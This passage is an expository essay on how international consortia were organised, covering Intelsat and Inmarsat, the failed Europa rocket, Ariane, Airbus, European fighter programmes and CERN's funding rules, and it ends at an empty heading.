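The treaty allowed members to build separate satellites, under rules that depended on their use. For domestic services, a member had to consult the board only about technical compatibility with Intelsat's use of frequencies and orbits. For international public services such as telephone calls, the member also had to consult the Assembly about avoiding "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Satellites solely for national security were exempt.

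The Assembly and the board had six months to give their opinions, which were only recommendations. These carried more weight in the United States, where the FCC made licences for competing systems conditional on a favourable finding.

In November 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies agreed to found Intersputnik, a separate organisation in which each member state had one vote regardless of how much it used the satellites. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, and some communist governments belonged to the American-led Intelsat. The United Nations Treaty Series records that China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after the government in Taiwan had left. In 1978 the government of reunified Vietnam declared that it would keep the country's membership.

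Private competition came from the United States. In 1981 the FCC let American, Canadian and Mexican domestic satellites carry traffic across those countries' borders. Equipment was getting cheaper, demand was growing, and some domestic operators wanted to expand worldwide (Hecker 2005, *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, GAO testimony to Congress). In 1983 several companies asked the FCC for permission to compete with Intelsat. The following year President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems.

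The American government attached two conditions to protect Intelsat. The new companies had to consult Intelsat under the treaty, and they could not connect to public telephone networks. They therefore concentrated on television and on private networks for large firms. PanAmSat, the first of them to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988. The FCC relaxed the telephone restriction in steps and planned to end it on 1 January 1997.

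By then the new companies were serious rivals in regional television, but broadcasters still tended to use Intelsat for transmissions across oceans. Intelsat had spare capacity and could reach ground stations in more than 136 countries.

### Fibre-optic cables and the uniform price

Cables hurt Intelsat's telephone business more than other satellites did. By 1982 Intelsat had almost caught up with the older copper cables in capacity. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, a 1985 Cato Institute article, puts its Atlantic capacity at 240 circuits in 1965 and about 42,000 in 1982, when cables of at least 500 miles offered about 44,500. A US FCC guideline had helped Intelsat by obliging AT&T, from 1971, to use satellites and cables about equally on its transatlantic routes.

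The FCC dropped that guideline in 1988, as fibre-optic cables were spreading. These cables carried far more calls than copper ones, without the delay and echo that callers noticed on satellite links. They reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. GAO took these figures from consultants to COMSAT, which had an interest in showing that it faced competition. But the US Justice Department and the FCC also regarded cables as Intelsat's main competitor in telephony.

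Cables are most economical on routes with heavy traffic between two points, and these routes supported the rest of Intelsat's network. The Cato Institute article estimated that about half of all Intelsat traffic began or ended in the United States, and argued that only the American routes were busy enough to attract a competitor.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that Intelsat has 800 circuits on busy routes, which cost $20 each to provide, and 200 on quiet routes, which cost $70 each. The total cost is $30,000, so a uniform price of $30 covers it. A rival that serves only the busy routes can charge $25 and still make a profit. If Intelsat loses half of its busy traffic to the rival, its remaining 600 circuits cost $22,000, or about $37 each. It can either raise the price for everyone and lose more of the busy traffic, or charge more on the quiet routes and abandon the uniform price. In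 reality Intelsat would be worse off than in this example, because a satellite costs much the same to run however few calls it carries.

The decline was slower than this example suggests. Intelsat charged lower rates to customers who bought more or signed longer contracts, so its prices were not completely uniform. GAO found in 1996 that its telephone business was still growing, although its share of world traffic was falling considerably. As late as March 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Seeks to Privatize Global Satellite Operators* reported that Intelsat carried nearly half of all international telephone traffic. Almost half of the world's countries still had no fibre-optic cable in 1996, and for many of them Intelsat remained hard to replace.

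### Did members keep rivals out?

Two American economists, Hahn and Kroszner, compared Intelsat in 1990 to AT&T when it had a virtual monopoly on US telephone service. Private satellite companies complained about having to ask permission from national regulators that were often among Intelsat's owners. According to FCC data, 71 per cent of Intelsat's Signatories were also regulators. A telephone ministry that licensed a competitor could reduce the value of its own investment in Intelsat and of the ground stations it had built to use the system.

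The companies told GAO that some countries excluded them by approving ground stations only if they used Intelsat satellites, or by charging prohibitive fees for the smaller dishes that private systems used. Other countries, they said, refused connection to the telephone network or withheld radio frequencies.

As a treaty organisation, Intelsat also paid no tax on its earnings, although its members might, and it was immune from lawsuits. PanAmSat's predecessors sued COMSAT in 1989 for anticompetitive conduct, but the courts held that the immunity covered what COMSAT did as a Signatory. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 1996 for lack of evidence.

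Intelsat also had an advantage in obtaining orbital positions. National governments submit requests for positions to the ITU, and the first applicant has a presumptive claim. The FCC forwarded Intelsat's requests within a day or two. It took more than five years on average to license the first two private American companies with international satellites, though it forwarded their requests before that process ended.

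COMSAT answered that rivals had entered the market despite all this and that cables had ended whatever dominance Intelsat once had. It also argued that Intelsat carried burdens that private firms did not. Because Intelsat had to serve every country, it bought general-purpose satellites that might do particular jobs less well than specialised ones. Its members also had to reach a consensus before it could act. The private companies disputed this last point, and according to a press report, Intelsat expected to complete a contract for an Asian television satellite in three months instead of the usual six to twelve.

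I think the complaint was largely justified, although the evidence has gaps. GAO had no usable data on prices and costs, it did not compare regulators country by country, and much of its information about exclusion came from Intelsat's competitors. But the ownership rules themselves created the conflict of interest, so showing that it existed did not depend on anyone's testimony. COMSAT's point about cables was also weaker than it looked, because in many countries the same telephone monopoly owned both the cable and the Intelsat share, so a new cable might put little pressure on prices.

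Intelsat's opinions on rival systems became another source of friction. Over the years it accepted that competitors could carry more and more telephone traffic without causing it significant economic harm, which a State Department official attributed to American pressure. In 1996, FCC officials said that Intelsat had considered the revenue it expected from an orbital position when judging whether an American company's satellite would cause technical interference. The FCC gave the company temporary permission to continue anyway. Intelsat's recommendations had once protected it in its largest market, but they gave it little protection when the American government stopped supporting them.

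### Privatisation

By the mid-1990s private competitors wanted Intelsat to lose its privileges, and many of its own members wanted it to make decisions faster. They disagreed on how far reform should go. GAO's *International Satellite Organizations*, from July 1996, describes a split between those who thought Intelsat and Inmarsat had finished their work and those who thought poorer countries and ships still needed them. Few member governments supported breaking them up entirely. Gleason, an official at the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, testified in 1997 that reform was slow because many members ran monopolies and liked things as they were.

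Intelsat took a first step towards privatisation in 1998, when it moved some of its satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. In 1999 it announced that it would become a private corporation. In March 2000 the US Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which set conditions on how Intelsat privatised. The new company could keep none of Intelsat's old privileges, most of its directors had to be independent of the former Signatories, and it had to sell shares to the public. If it failed to comply, the FCC could restrict its licences to serve the United States. The European Commission warned in August 2000 that it might bring a trade dispute if the United States used the Act against European interests, but no dispute followed.

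On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda. Each Signatory received shares in proportion to its investment, so the owners stayed mostly the same at first. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) calculated that former Signatories held 86.1 per cent of the company in July 2001 and still held 76.6 per cent in May 2004. COMSAT, by then part of the defence company Lockheed Martin, had 21.8 per cent on both dates.

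Congress had wanted the public share sale to loosen these ties, but it repeatedly postponed the deadline. In October 2004 it let Intelsat skip the sale if the former Signatories' ownership had fallen substantially by other means. Four private investors completed their purchase of the whole company on 28 January 2005, and in April the FCC accepted that this met the condition.

Most of the five satellite companies and six independent experts GAO interviewed said access to foreign markets had improved, but they gave the ORBIT Act little credit. They attributed the improvement to world trade agreements on telecommunications and the privatisation of national telephone companies. Only one company credited the Act directly, for breaking the ownership link between national telephone companies and Intelsat. Hecker gave Congress the same general finding in 2005. The sample was small, but these views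 are consistent with the timing, since the trade agreements and Intelsat's decision to privatise both came before the Act.

Some obstacles remained after the change of ownership. Companies told GAO that certain governments favoured domestic satellites, controlled broadcast content or made licensing slow and expensive. Some customers also stayed with Intelsat because they had dealt with it for decades and owned equipment built for its satellites.

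The member states kept the treaty body ITSO to oversee Intelsat's public-service duties. Under a contract called the Public Services Agreement, the company must maintain worldwide connections and honour commitments to customers who depend on it in poor or badly connected countries. ITSO owns no satellites, so it needed help to make this contract last through changes of ownership, and the American regulator, the FCC, became an important guarantor. In 2006 ITSO asked the FCC to write safeguards into Intelsat's American licences, and the FCC (2013) reports that it added two in 2008. They oblige Intelsat to stay in the agreement and prevent any other company from counting as its successor unless it accepts the same duties.

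In July 2006 Intelsat took over PanAmSat, its first private global rival. A British investment firm then bought control of Intelsat, which first sold shares to the public in April 2013, more than eleven years after the original deadline. It filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2020 with nearly $15 billion of debt and emerged in February 2022. SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought it in July 2025 for $3.1 billion. SES had already acquired New Skies in 2006, so the purchase brought both parts of the former treaty organisation under one owner.

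### Inmarsat: the system that Cold War rivals shared

Ships out of sight of land had long relied on radio links that could fail when they were most needed. In September 1976, governments concluded the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) in London to establish an organisation that would improve communications at sea, including those for distress and safety. The convention required Inmarsat's satellites to be open to ships of all nations.

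Twenty-eight states had joined the Inmarsat convention when it came into force on 16 July 1979. The United States joined that February and the Soviet Union four weeks later. Ukraine and Byelorussia, then Soviet republics, became separate parties with their own votes in the Assembly, and Poland, Bulgaria and China were also members. The Soviet Union also took one of the largest initial investment shares. The convention could take effect only after states with 95 per cent of the initial investment had joined, so it could hardly have started if either superpower had stayed out.

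Inmarsat's founders adapted Intelsat's structure. Each state had one vote in the Assembly and named a Signatory to invest. A Council of 22 ran the system, with 18 seats for the largest investors or groups of investors and four for members the Assembly elected for regional balance. Substantive decisions needed a majority of Council members who together held at least two-thirds of the votes. Unlike Intelsat, Inmarsat had no other way to pass them, so members with more than a third of the votes could always block them.

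Inmarsat's founders set the voting limit at 25 per cent, compared with 40 per cent at Intelsat. An investor entitled to more could keep the extra votes only if it offered the surplus investment to the other members and nobody wanted it. If it refused to offer the surplus, the extra votes were divided equally among the rest of the Council. COMSAT, which represented the United States in both organisations, held 23 per cent of Inmarsat in 1996.

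The way members earned votes helps to explain why the Soviet Union joined Inmarsat after staying out of Intelsat. In both organisations, votes depended on investment, which in turn depended on how much a member used the satellites. The Soviet Union had little international telephone traffic but one of the world's largest merchant fleets. Inmarsat's operating agreement (*INMARSAT 0A*) divided each use of the satellites equally between a ship part and a land part, so a country with many ships could earn a large share even if it made few calls from land. The Soviet Union became one of Inmarsat's leading members, whereas it would have been a minor investor in the American-led Intelsat.

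The service was also more useful to each side if the other took part. A sinking ship needs help from the nearest vessel, whatever its flag, so excluding a large fleet would have made the sea less safe for everyone. The same is true to some extent of any telephone network, but a Western government could more easily do without most calls to Moscow than without help from nearby Soviet ships in an emergency.

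The two superpowers could share the system without sharing much technology. Inmarsat could lease satellites instead of building them, and its contractors normally kept ownership of their inventions. Members had a right to use technical information from research that Inmarsat paid for, but the convention let it hire firms whose national laws restricted disclosure. This exception mattered because American firms were the leading satellite builders and their government controlled exports. The convention, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, also limited Inmarsat to peaceful purposes and left members free to run separate satellites for national security, so neither superpower had to route its military traffic through the shared system.

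Ground stations had to be on a member's territory and owned by members or their companies, unless the Council made an exception. The Soviet Union could therefore connect its own ships through stations on its own soil. It probably also helped that the UN's maritime agency, to which both superpowers belonged, registered the treaty, and that Inmarsat had its headquarters in London. Intelsat had begun as an American project and an instrument of Cold War competition.

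None of this proves that the design overcame the rivalry. The negotiators also worked during détente, and a proposal requiring either side to give up a military advantage would probably have failed under the same voting rules.

Inmarsat became a private company on 15 April 1999, before the ORBIT Act was passed and two years before Intelsat was privatised. It faced less competition than Intelsat. In 1996 it was still the only global provider of mobile satellite services, with about 70 per cent of its business at sea. But several companies planned satellite telephones for use on land, and Inmarsat had set up an affiliate, ICO, to enter the same market. Competitors feared that ICO would inherit Inmarsat's radio frequencies and its friendly relations with regulators. Like Intelsat, Inmarsat had to show that its former Signatories had reduced their ownership, and the FCC accepted in June 2005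 that they had.

A small treaty organisation, now called IMSO, remained to oversee the distress service. Its convention, in the consolidated text from IMSO (2024), refers to the capabilities that the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea specifies. IMSO therefore has a more precise standard to apply than ITSO. It is easier to test whether a ship's distress call gets through than to decide whether a poor country has received adequate service at a fair price.

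## The Europa rocket and Airbus: two ways to divide work among national industries

Intelsat bought its satellites from whichever firm made the best offer, usually an American one. Several European governments wanted joint projects that would build up their own industries, so they gave each country a part of the product to make. In the 1960s they tried this with a rocket called Europa, which never put a satellite into orbit. From 1970 France and West Germany, later joined by Spain and Britain, took the same approach to airliners with Airbus, which became so successful that people now call for an "Airbus for AI". Unlike the Europa programme, Airbus gave one body authority over the whole aircraft and had to sell it to outside customers.

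### A rocket in national stages

In April 1960 the British government cancelled Blue Streak, a ballistic missile on which it had spent about £60 million, and then proposed it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher, which became Europa. According to Krige, in *The European space system*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hoped to recover some of the money and to show that Britain would be a reliable member of the European Economic Community. President de Gaulle had reason to agree because France wanted British rocket technology, some of it originally American, for its own nuclear missiles.

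Britain negotiated from a weak position. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, report that it was paying £350,000 a month to keep the Blue Streak team and facilities on hold while it looked for partners. It first proposed to share the estimated £70 million cost in proportion to national income, with no country paying more than 25 per cent. At a conference in Strasbourg in early 1961, it ended up offering to pay a third, with shares of 20.57 per cent for France, 18.92 per cent for West Germany and 9.78 per cent for Italy. Australia expected full membership in return for the use of its rocket range at Woomera.

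The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) began in 1964 with seven members. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium provided a guidance station and the Netherlands the radio links for flight data. Each government placed contracts with its own firms, and ELDO's secretariat could do little more than check their cost estimates. By contrast, the members of CERN and of ESRO, the European organisation for scientific satellites, paid into a central fund, which management used to hire contractors.

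Krige gives several reasons for ELDO's arrangement. Blue Streak was almost ready to fly and Britain already had its contracts in place, whereas West Germany had barely started. National control also allowed work to begin before parliaments had ratified the treaty. Above all, it let each government decide how much knowledge of military or commercial value to share with its partners. But engineers building one stage need to know a lot about the next, and this structure made it easy for governments to withhold that information.

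The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi warned in December 1961 that it would be hard to match three stages and a satellite from four countries. Participants later blamed politicians for ignoring such advice, but Krige disagrees because the experts were divided too. In the spring of 1961, a German panel of engineers, scientists, financiers and industrialists unanimously recommended joining the project, partly as a way for Germany to return to rocketry after the war. Some of the scientists who objected also feared that the rocket would reduce their research budgets.

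### Eleven launches and an inquiry

Blue Streak first flew from Woomera on 5 June 1964, according to ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014). The British stage worked well from early on, but the upper stages did not.

| Date | What flew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–66 | Blue Streak without working upper stages, five times | Four successes |
| August and December 1967 | British and French stages | French stage failed both times |
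| November 1968 | All three stages | German stage stopped five seconds after ignition |
| July 1969 | All three stages | German stage failed to start |
| June 1970 | All three stages | German stage worked, but the nose cover did not separate |
| November 1971 | Europa II, an improved version | Guidance computer failed and the rocket broke up |

Costs rose throughout the programme. In July 1966 ministers set a ceiling of 626 million accounting units, each worth about one US dollar, including a reserve of 107 million. By May 1968 a working group had found that only 22 million of the reserve remained, and it expected the programme to cost between 710 and 770 million. Britain refused to pay anything above the ceiling because it saw no economic use for the rocket.

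The secretariat drew up a cheaper plan that spared the work already well advanced. The cuts therefore fell mainly on Italy's satellite and Belgium's tracking equipment, and both countries demanded similar work elsewhere as compensation. When each country owns a component, dropping one also removes its owner's reason to pay. In 1969 Britain and Italy negotiated lower contributions. Belgium, France, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to make up Italy's shortfall and absorb any further overruns.

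After the 1971 failure, ELDO asked its incoming Secretary General, the French general Robert Aubinière, to examine the management as well as the rocket. His commission found, in a May 1972 report summarised by Krige and Russo, that ELDO had no central team with technical authority over the whole vehicle. Most of its contracts had gaps, such as incomplete specifications, and the contractors tended to see its staff as bureaucrats. The guidance computer was a prototype from the Jaguar fighter programme, which had since stopped using it in favour of a replacement. The commission thought that simple faults such as poor wiring in the third stage had probably stopped the computer. Different firms had made the electrical systems in the upper and lower parts of that stage, and the wiring connecting the two systems broke basic rules for separating signals from power supplies.

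Both firms, MBB and ERNO, were German, so national borders cannot explain this fault. A third German company was supposed to manage the entire stage, but it did not take responsibility for the connection either. The commission estimated that the rocket could still be launched with its national stages in the summer of 1973, given another 21 to 27 million units and a secretariat able to impose its decisions on contractors. Ministers had already tried to strengthen the secretariat in 1966, evidently without giving it enough power.

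The governments did not try again. West Germany had become more interested in working with NASA on the space shuttle, and it considered Europa III, the planned successor, far too expensive at 565 million units. ELDO abandoned Europa III at the end of 1972. On 27 April 1973, France and West Germany stopped Europa II as well, while the next rocket was on its way to the launch site in French Guiana.

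### Ariane and optional programmes

By then France could offer a simpler launcher, later named Ariane, which its space agency, CNES, had designed in 1972 based on the first stage of Europa III. French officials who wanted an independent rocket had gained a strong argument from Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite. NASA was willing to launch it as an experiment, but commercial use would require the support of either the American government or two-thirds of Intelsat's members. The rules protecting Intelsat from competition therefore contributed to the development of Ariane, which competed with American rockets.

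France offered to pay for most of Ariane and to bear the risks of development. In return, CNES would direct the project and a French company would be the prime contractor, responsible for the whole rocket. This company would choose its foreign suppliers on cost, quality and delivery time. Other countries could still get work, but none would have a stage of its own to manage.

Ministers could agree on Ariane only by combining it with projects that other countries wanted. West Germany wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the space shuttle, and Britain wanted Marots, a satellite for communications with ships. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the talks, later compared them to a poker game in which nobody would join another country's project without support for their own. The ministers reached a deal at five in the morning on 1 August 1973. The contributions did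 not cover the costs, so they assigned the shortfall to "Italy and others", although Italy had not yet decided.

| Share of cost (per cent) | France | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 62.5 | about 18.5 | about 2.5 |
| Spacelab | 10.0 | 52.6 | 6.3 |
| Marots | 15.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |

The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced both ELDO and ESRO, kept this approach. Ten governments signed its convention in May 1975. All members must contribute to the science programme in proportion to national income, but they choose which other programmes to join and how much to pay. This keeps a reluctant member from holding up a project, as Britain did in ELDO. It also means a project needs at least one government willing to pay for a large part of it.

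Ariane first flew in December 1979. By November 2025, 248 of the family's 260 launches had succeeded. Arianespace, a company founded in 1980, sold the launches to customers around the world. The new management structure probably contributed to this success, but the engineers also had ten more years of experience than when they started on Europa. Krige notes that CNES had built up much of its expertise through work on the failed rocket.

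### The use and cost of fair return

ESA also inherited fair return, the principle that each country's share of the contracts should roughly match its share of the contributions. Without it in the 1960s, France's share of ESRO's contracts was about twice its share of the contributions, a return coefficient of about 2. Italy's coefficient was about 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's were between 0.3 and 0.4. This imbalance led Spain to threaten to leave in 1968 and Denmark to do the same in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites on which its firms had little work, which set a precedent for ESA's optional programmes.

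ESRO tried to correct the imbalance when it compared bids from groups of companies in different countries, by considering which group would do most to bring every member state's coefficient closer to 1. Bidders therefore had a reason to look for suppliers in countries with low coefficients, even when suppliers at home were cheaper.

The cost of fair return is hard to measure because nobody can observe the bids that the same companies would have made without the rule. The direct cost is the difference in price between the cheapest suitable supplier and the one the bidder chooses for its nationality. Using more suppliers also adds indirect costs, because there are more contracts to manage and more parts that may not fit together. In 1968 European ministers agreed to pay up to 125 per cent of the price of a comparable foreign launcher to use a European one, after considering 150 per cent. That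 limit was the most they would pay for independence in rockets, and it doesn't show how much fair return cost them.

Mario Draghi recommended phasing out fair return in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, arguing that it fragments supply chains and duplicates capacity. ESA has already begun to relax the rule for launchers. It shortlisted five companies for its European Launcher Challenge in July 2025, and governments decided that November how much to pay towards each. Governments still mostly support companies from their own countries, but ESA no longer has to find work for all these companies on the same rocket.

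### Airbus: national factories and a single seller

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in September 1967 to develop a large airliner, the A300. In December 1968 its designers reduced it from about 300 seats to 250 because they doubted that airlines would buy the larger version. The smaller aircraft could use engines already under development for American airliners and no longer needed the new Rolls-Royce engine that Britain had counted on. The British government, which also doubted that the aircraft would sell, withdrew in April 1969. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a contractor with its own money and West German help.

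The French and German partners founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970, and each held half. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a type of partnership in French law that needs no capital and whose members are liable for its debts. The Spanish company CASA joined in 1971 with 4.2 per cent. British Aerospace, the state-owned successor to Hawker Siddeley's aircraft business, joined in January 1979 with 20 per cent, which left the French and German partners with 37.9 per cent each.

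The partners divided the aircraft much as ELDO had divided its rocket, and as the members of the ITER fusion project would later divide a reactor. French factories made the cockpit and part of the central fuselage, German ones most of the remaining fuselage, British ones the wings and Spanish ones the horizontal tail. They sent large, nearly complete sections to Toulouse for assembly. But Airbus Industrie set the specifications, coordinated the design, tested the aircraft and sold them. If a wing did not fit, Airbus had to fix the problem before it could deliver the aircraft. The partners also kept broadly the same tasks on later models, so each factory could improve through repetition, whereas the companies that built Europa's upper stages flew only a few of them.

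The A300 entered service in 1974 but sold poorly at first, and airlines ordered hardly any in 1976. The breakthrough came in 1978, when the American airline Eastern ordered 23 after trying four for six months. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, by 305 to 281. In 2024 Airbus delivered 766 aircraft and Boeing 348, although Boeing had quality problems and a strike that year.

Public money made this growth possible. Governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each new model, and Airbus repaid them with a levy on every aircraft it delivered, so the governments carried part of the commercial risk. Ignoring interest, a government that lent €3 billion and received €5 million per aircraft would recover its money after 600 deliveries, but would lose half of it if Airbus delivered only 300.

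In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit such loans to a third of development costs. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the loans were subsidies because their terms were better than the market would have offered, and that they had caused Boeing to lose sales. It upheld a finding that without the loans Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when it did. The EU won a parallel case over American support for Boeing. WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the EU against about $4 billion of American trade. In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the resulting tariffs for five years.

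These rulings make it difficult to treat Airbus's sales as proof of commercial efficiency. But subsidies cannot explain why Airbus succeeded where Europa failed, because governments paid for Europa too. Airliners were easier in some ways, because European companies had built them before and the partners had fewer military secrets to protect.

The consortium also had a serious weakness, because each partner was both an owner and a supplier of Airbus and did not have to show the others its costs. A partner could gain by charging more for its parts, while all the partners shared the resulting loss of profit. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one company, EADS. Airbus became an ordinary company the following year, with EADS owning 80 per cent and Britain's BAE Systems owning the other 20 per cent, which it sold in 2006. France and Germany remain shareholders, with about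 10 per cent each, according to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*.

### What joint development costs

Defence economists use a rule of thumb to estimate the extra cost of dividing development among several countries. If one country would spend C to develop something alone, n equal partners will together spend C multiplied by the square root of n:

total cost = C × √n

cost to each partner = C ÷ √n

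| Partners | Total cost | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | 1.41C | 0.71C |
| 3 | 1.73C | 0.58C |
| 4 | 2C | 0.50C |

Four partners therefore spend 2C in total, twice as much as one country would alone, but each pays only 0.5C. The extra spending covers things such as committees, duplicate test facilities and changes to make the parts fit. Four separate national projects would have cost 4C. A fourth partner adds 0.27C to the total but contributes 0.5C, so the other three still pay less.

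The rule covers only development. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* adds that partners can also save on production, because a longer production run lowers the cost of each unit. But the rule compares a joint project only with developing the same product alone. A country that could buy a foreign product might do better that way, which was Britain's argument against Europa.

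There is little evidence for the square root. Some estimators replace it with another power of n between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.8 instead of 0.5, four partners spend about 3C and each saves only a quarter. The right value is very hard to find because countries do not develop the same aircraft both alone and together.

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the related belief that projects become less efficient with more than two partners. They found no evidence that additional partners lengthened development, and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing supported the same conclusion. This is evidence against the assumption that larger partnerships must be slower, but the sample was small and the study measured time, so it does not contradict the square-root rule on cost.

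ELDO allows a rough comparison between the costs of a joint rocket and a national one. British officials estimated in 1961 that an all-British rocket would cost £58 million. They added £12 million for using foreign upper stages, but admitted that they had no valid basis for that figure. This made the joint rocket 21 per cent more expensive, whereas the square-root rule predicts 100 per cent for the four countries that built the stages and the satellite. Krige says ELDO's budget eventually grew almost fourfold. Only part of that increase can be due to the partnership, because ELDO's members also made the programme more ambitious, and a purely British rocket might have gone over budget too.

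### Two fighter programmes

European governments are still trying to work out how to divide combat aircraft projects among their national industries. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a fighter for about 2040, with drones and a shared data network, at an estimated cost of €80–100 billion. Britain, Italy and Japan started a rival project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in December 2022 and aim to have their fighter in service from 2035.

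FCAS collapsed in June 2026. The original agreement put the French company Dassault in charge of the fighter and Airbus in charge of the drones, but Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership on the fighter. The two companies quarrelled over control, revenue and access to technology, and Antena 3 reports that Dassault refused to share patents and sensitive information. When the project collapsed, the governments had committed about €3.4 billion but had no demonstrator that could fly, according to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*.

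Naming a lead company, as France had done for Ariane, was therefore not enough. France had paid for nearly two-thirds of Ariane, so its partners had reason to accept French leadership. In FCAS the three countries took part as equals, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace* (2026), so it was harder to justify giving control to one country's company.

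The governments may also have needed different aircraft. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that France required a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany did not. President Macron's office replied that these needs had been clear from the start, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). The French Dispatch argues that Germany and Airbus had prepared their exit in advance. Airbus and seven other companies announced a new alliance within days, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*, but it was prudent to have an alternative ready after months of open dispute.

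GCAP is organised more like Airbus. A joint company, Edgewing, leads the development of the aircraft, and BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of it. The three governments supervise the programme through a joint organisation based in Reading, England. In July 2026 they awarded a development contract worth £4.6 billion, Kington (2026) reported in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*. The partnership still depends on each national budget. Two days earlier, Kington (2026) had reported in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* that Britain found its share of the money on the day the programme's cash was due to run out. All three governments remained committed in late 2026, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation in new fighter programme*, but they have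 yet to show that the arrangement can produce a working fighter.

France now plans to build its own aircraft. By the square-root rule, developing the FCAS fighter alone would cost France about 73 per cent more than its share as one of three equal partners. Germany intends to choose between two options by the end of March 2027, according to dpa's *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). Germany could join GCAP, as the British prime minister proposed in October, or Airbus could lead a new project with other European partners, possibly including Sweden's Saab.

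If Germany joined GCAP as a fourth equal partner, the rule suggests that development would cost 15 per cent more in total but about 13 per cent less for each existing member. The members would have to weigh that saving against delay, which Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has acknowledged its entry might cause. The existing members have already divided the work, and Libertad Digital says that a report by German officials favours a new project for that reason. A new project would give German companies more of the design work, but the aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s.

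## CERN and ITER: paying in money or in parts

The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, make most of their contributions by supplying parts of the machine. They chose this arrangement because each wanted its own companies to learn by building, as the partners in Europe's fighter programmes do. The members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, instead pay money into a central budget. Both are treaty organisations that build very large research machines, so comparing them gives some idea of how the form of contribution affects a project.

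### How CERN's members pay and vote

After the Second World War many European physicists left for the United States, which could afford much larger particle accelerators than any single European country. The French physicist Louis de Broglie raised the idea of a shared laboratory in a message to a 1949 conference in Lausanne, reprinted in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. UNESCO passed a resolution on the idea the next year. In 1953 twelve states, including West Germany and several countries Germany had recently occupied, took part in the conference that approved CERN's permanent treaty, according to the record on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website.

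Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members contribute in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. But each member has one vote in the Council, however much it pays, and a budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If all twelve founding states voted, the eight smallest contributors could pass a budget that the four largest opposed.

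Large contributors have other protections. The Council can cap the percentage of a programme's cost that any one member pays. It can also set a minimum period of participation in a programme and a spending limit for that period. It cannot later change any of these terms if a member taking part in the programme votes against the change. Members can leave with between one and two years' notice. Spain left in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and returned in 1983.

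The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. Companies have no seat on the Council and take part only as suppliers. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring of superconducting magnets 27 km long, CERN ordered 1,232 main magnets from three companies in France, Italy and Germany. It gave all three the same design and supplied the superconducting cable, so any magnet could go next to any other.

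### Purchasing and the LHC's cost overrun

CERN's members also want contracts for their own industries. CERN calculates a return coefficient for each country, much as the European Space Agency does under fair return, but it normally awards larger supply contracts to the lowest adequate bid. If that bid comes from a country that already has its share of contracts, CERN can let bidders from under-represented countries match it, provided their own bids were no more than 20 per cent higher.

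Suppose a company in a well-represented country offers a part for 1 million Swiss francs and one in an under-represented country asks for 1.15 million. The second company can win the contract by cutting its price to 1 million. CERN pays no more than it would without the rule, and the second company bears the difference. But the rule does little for a country whose companies cannot come within 20 per cent of the best price, and a company that loses a contract after making the lowest bid may not bother to bid again.

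The LHC strained CERN's central budget. Governments approved the project in 1994 and cut their contributions two years later, which left little reserve for mistakes. In 2001 CERN found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than its budget of 2.6 billion, an overrun of 18 per cent. The magnets accounted for 180 million of the increase.

The members did not agree to raise their contributions to cover the overrun, so CERN cut other research, reduced its staff, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and postponed the collider's start from 2005 to 2007. An outside committee headed by Robert Aymar, a French physicist who had led the design of ITER, reviewed the project, and the Council then made him Director-General. The collider first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later because of a faulty electrical connection, and restarted in November 2009.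 In 2012 it produced the evidence for the Higgs boson, the particle it was mainly built to find.

CERN could absorb the overrun because the same management controlled the accelerator and the rest of the laboratory's budget. It delayed or cancelled other physicists' experiments to free the money. A body that exists to build a single machine could not do this because it has no other programmes to cut.

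### What CERN can do because it has no product to protect

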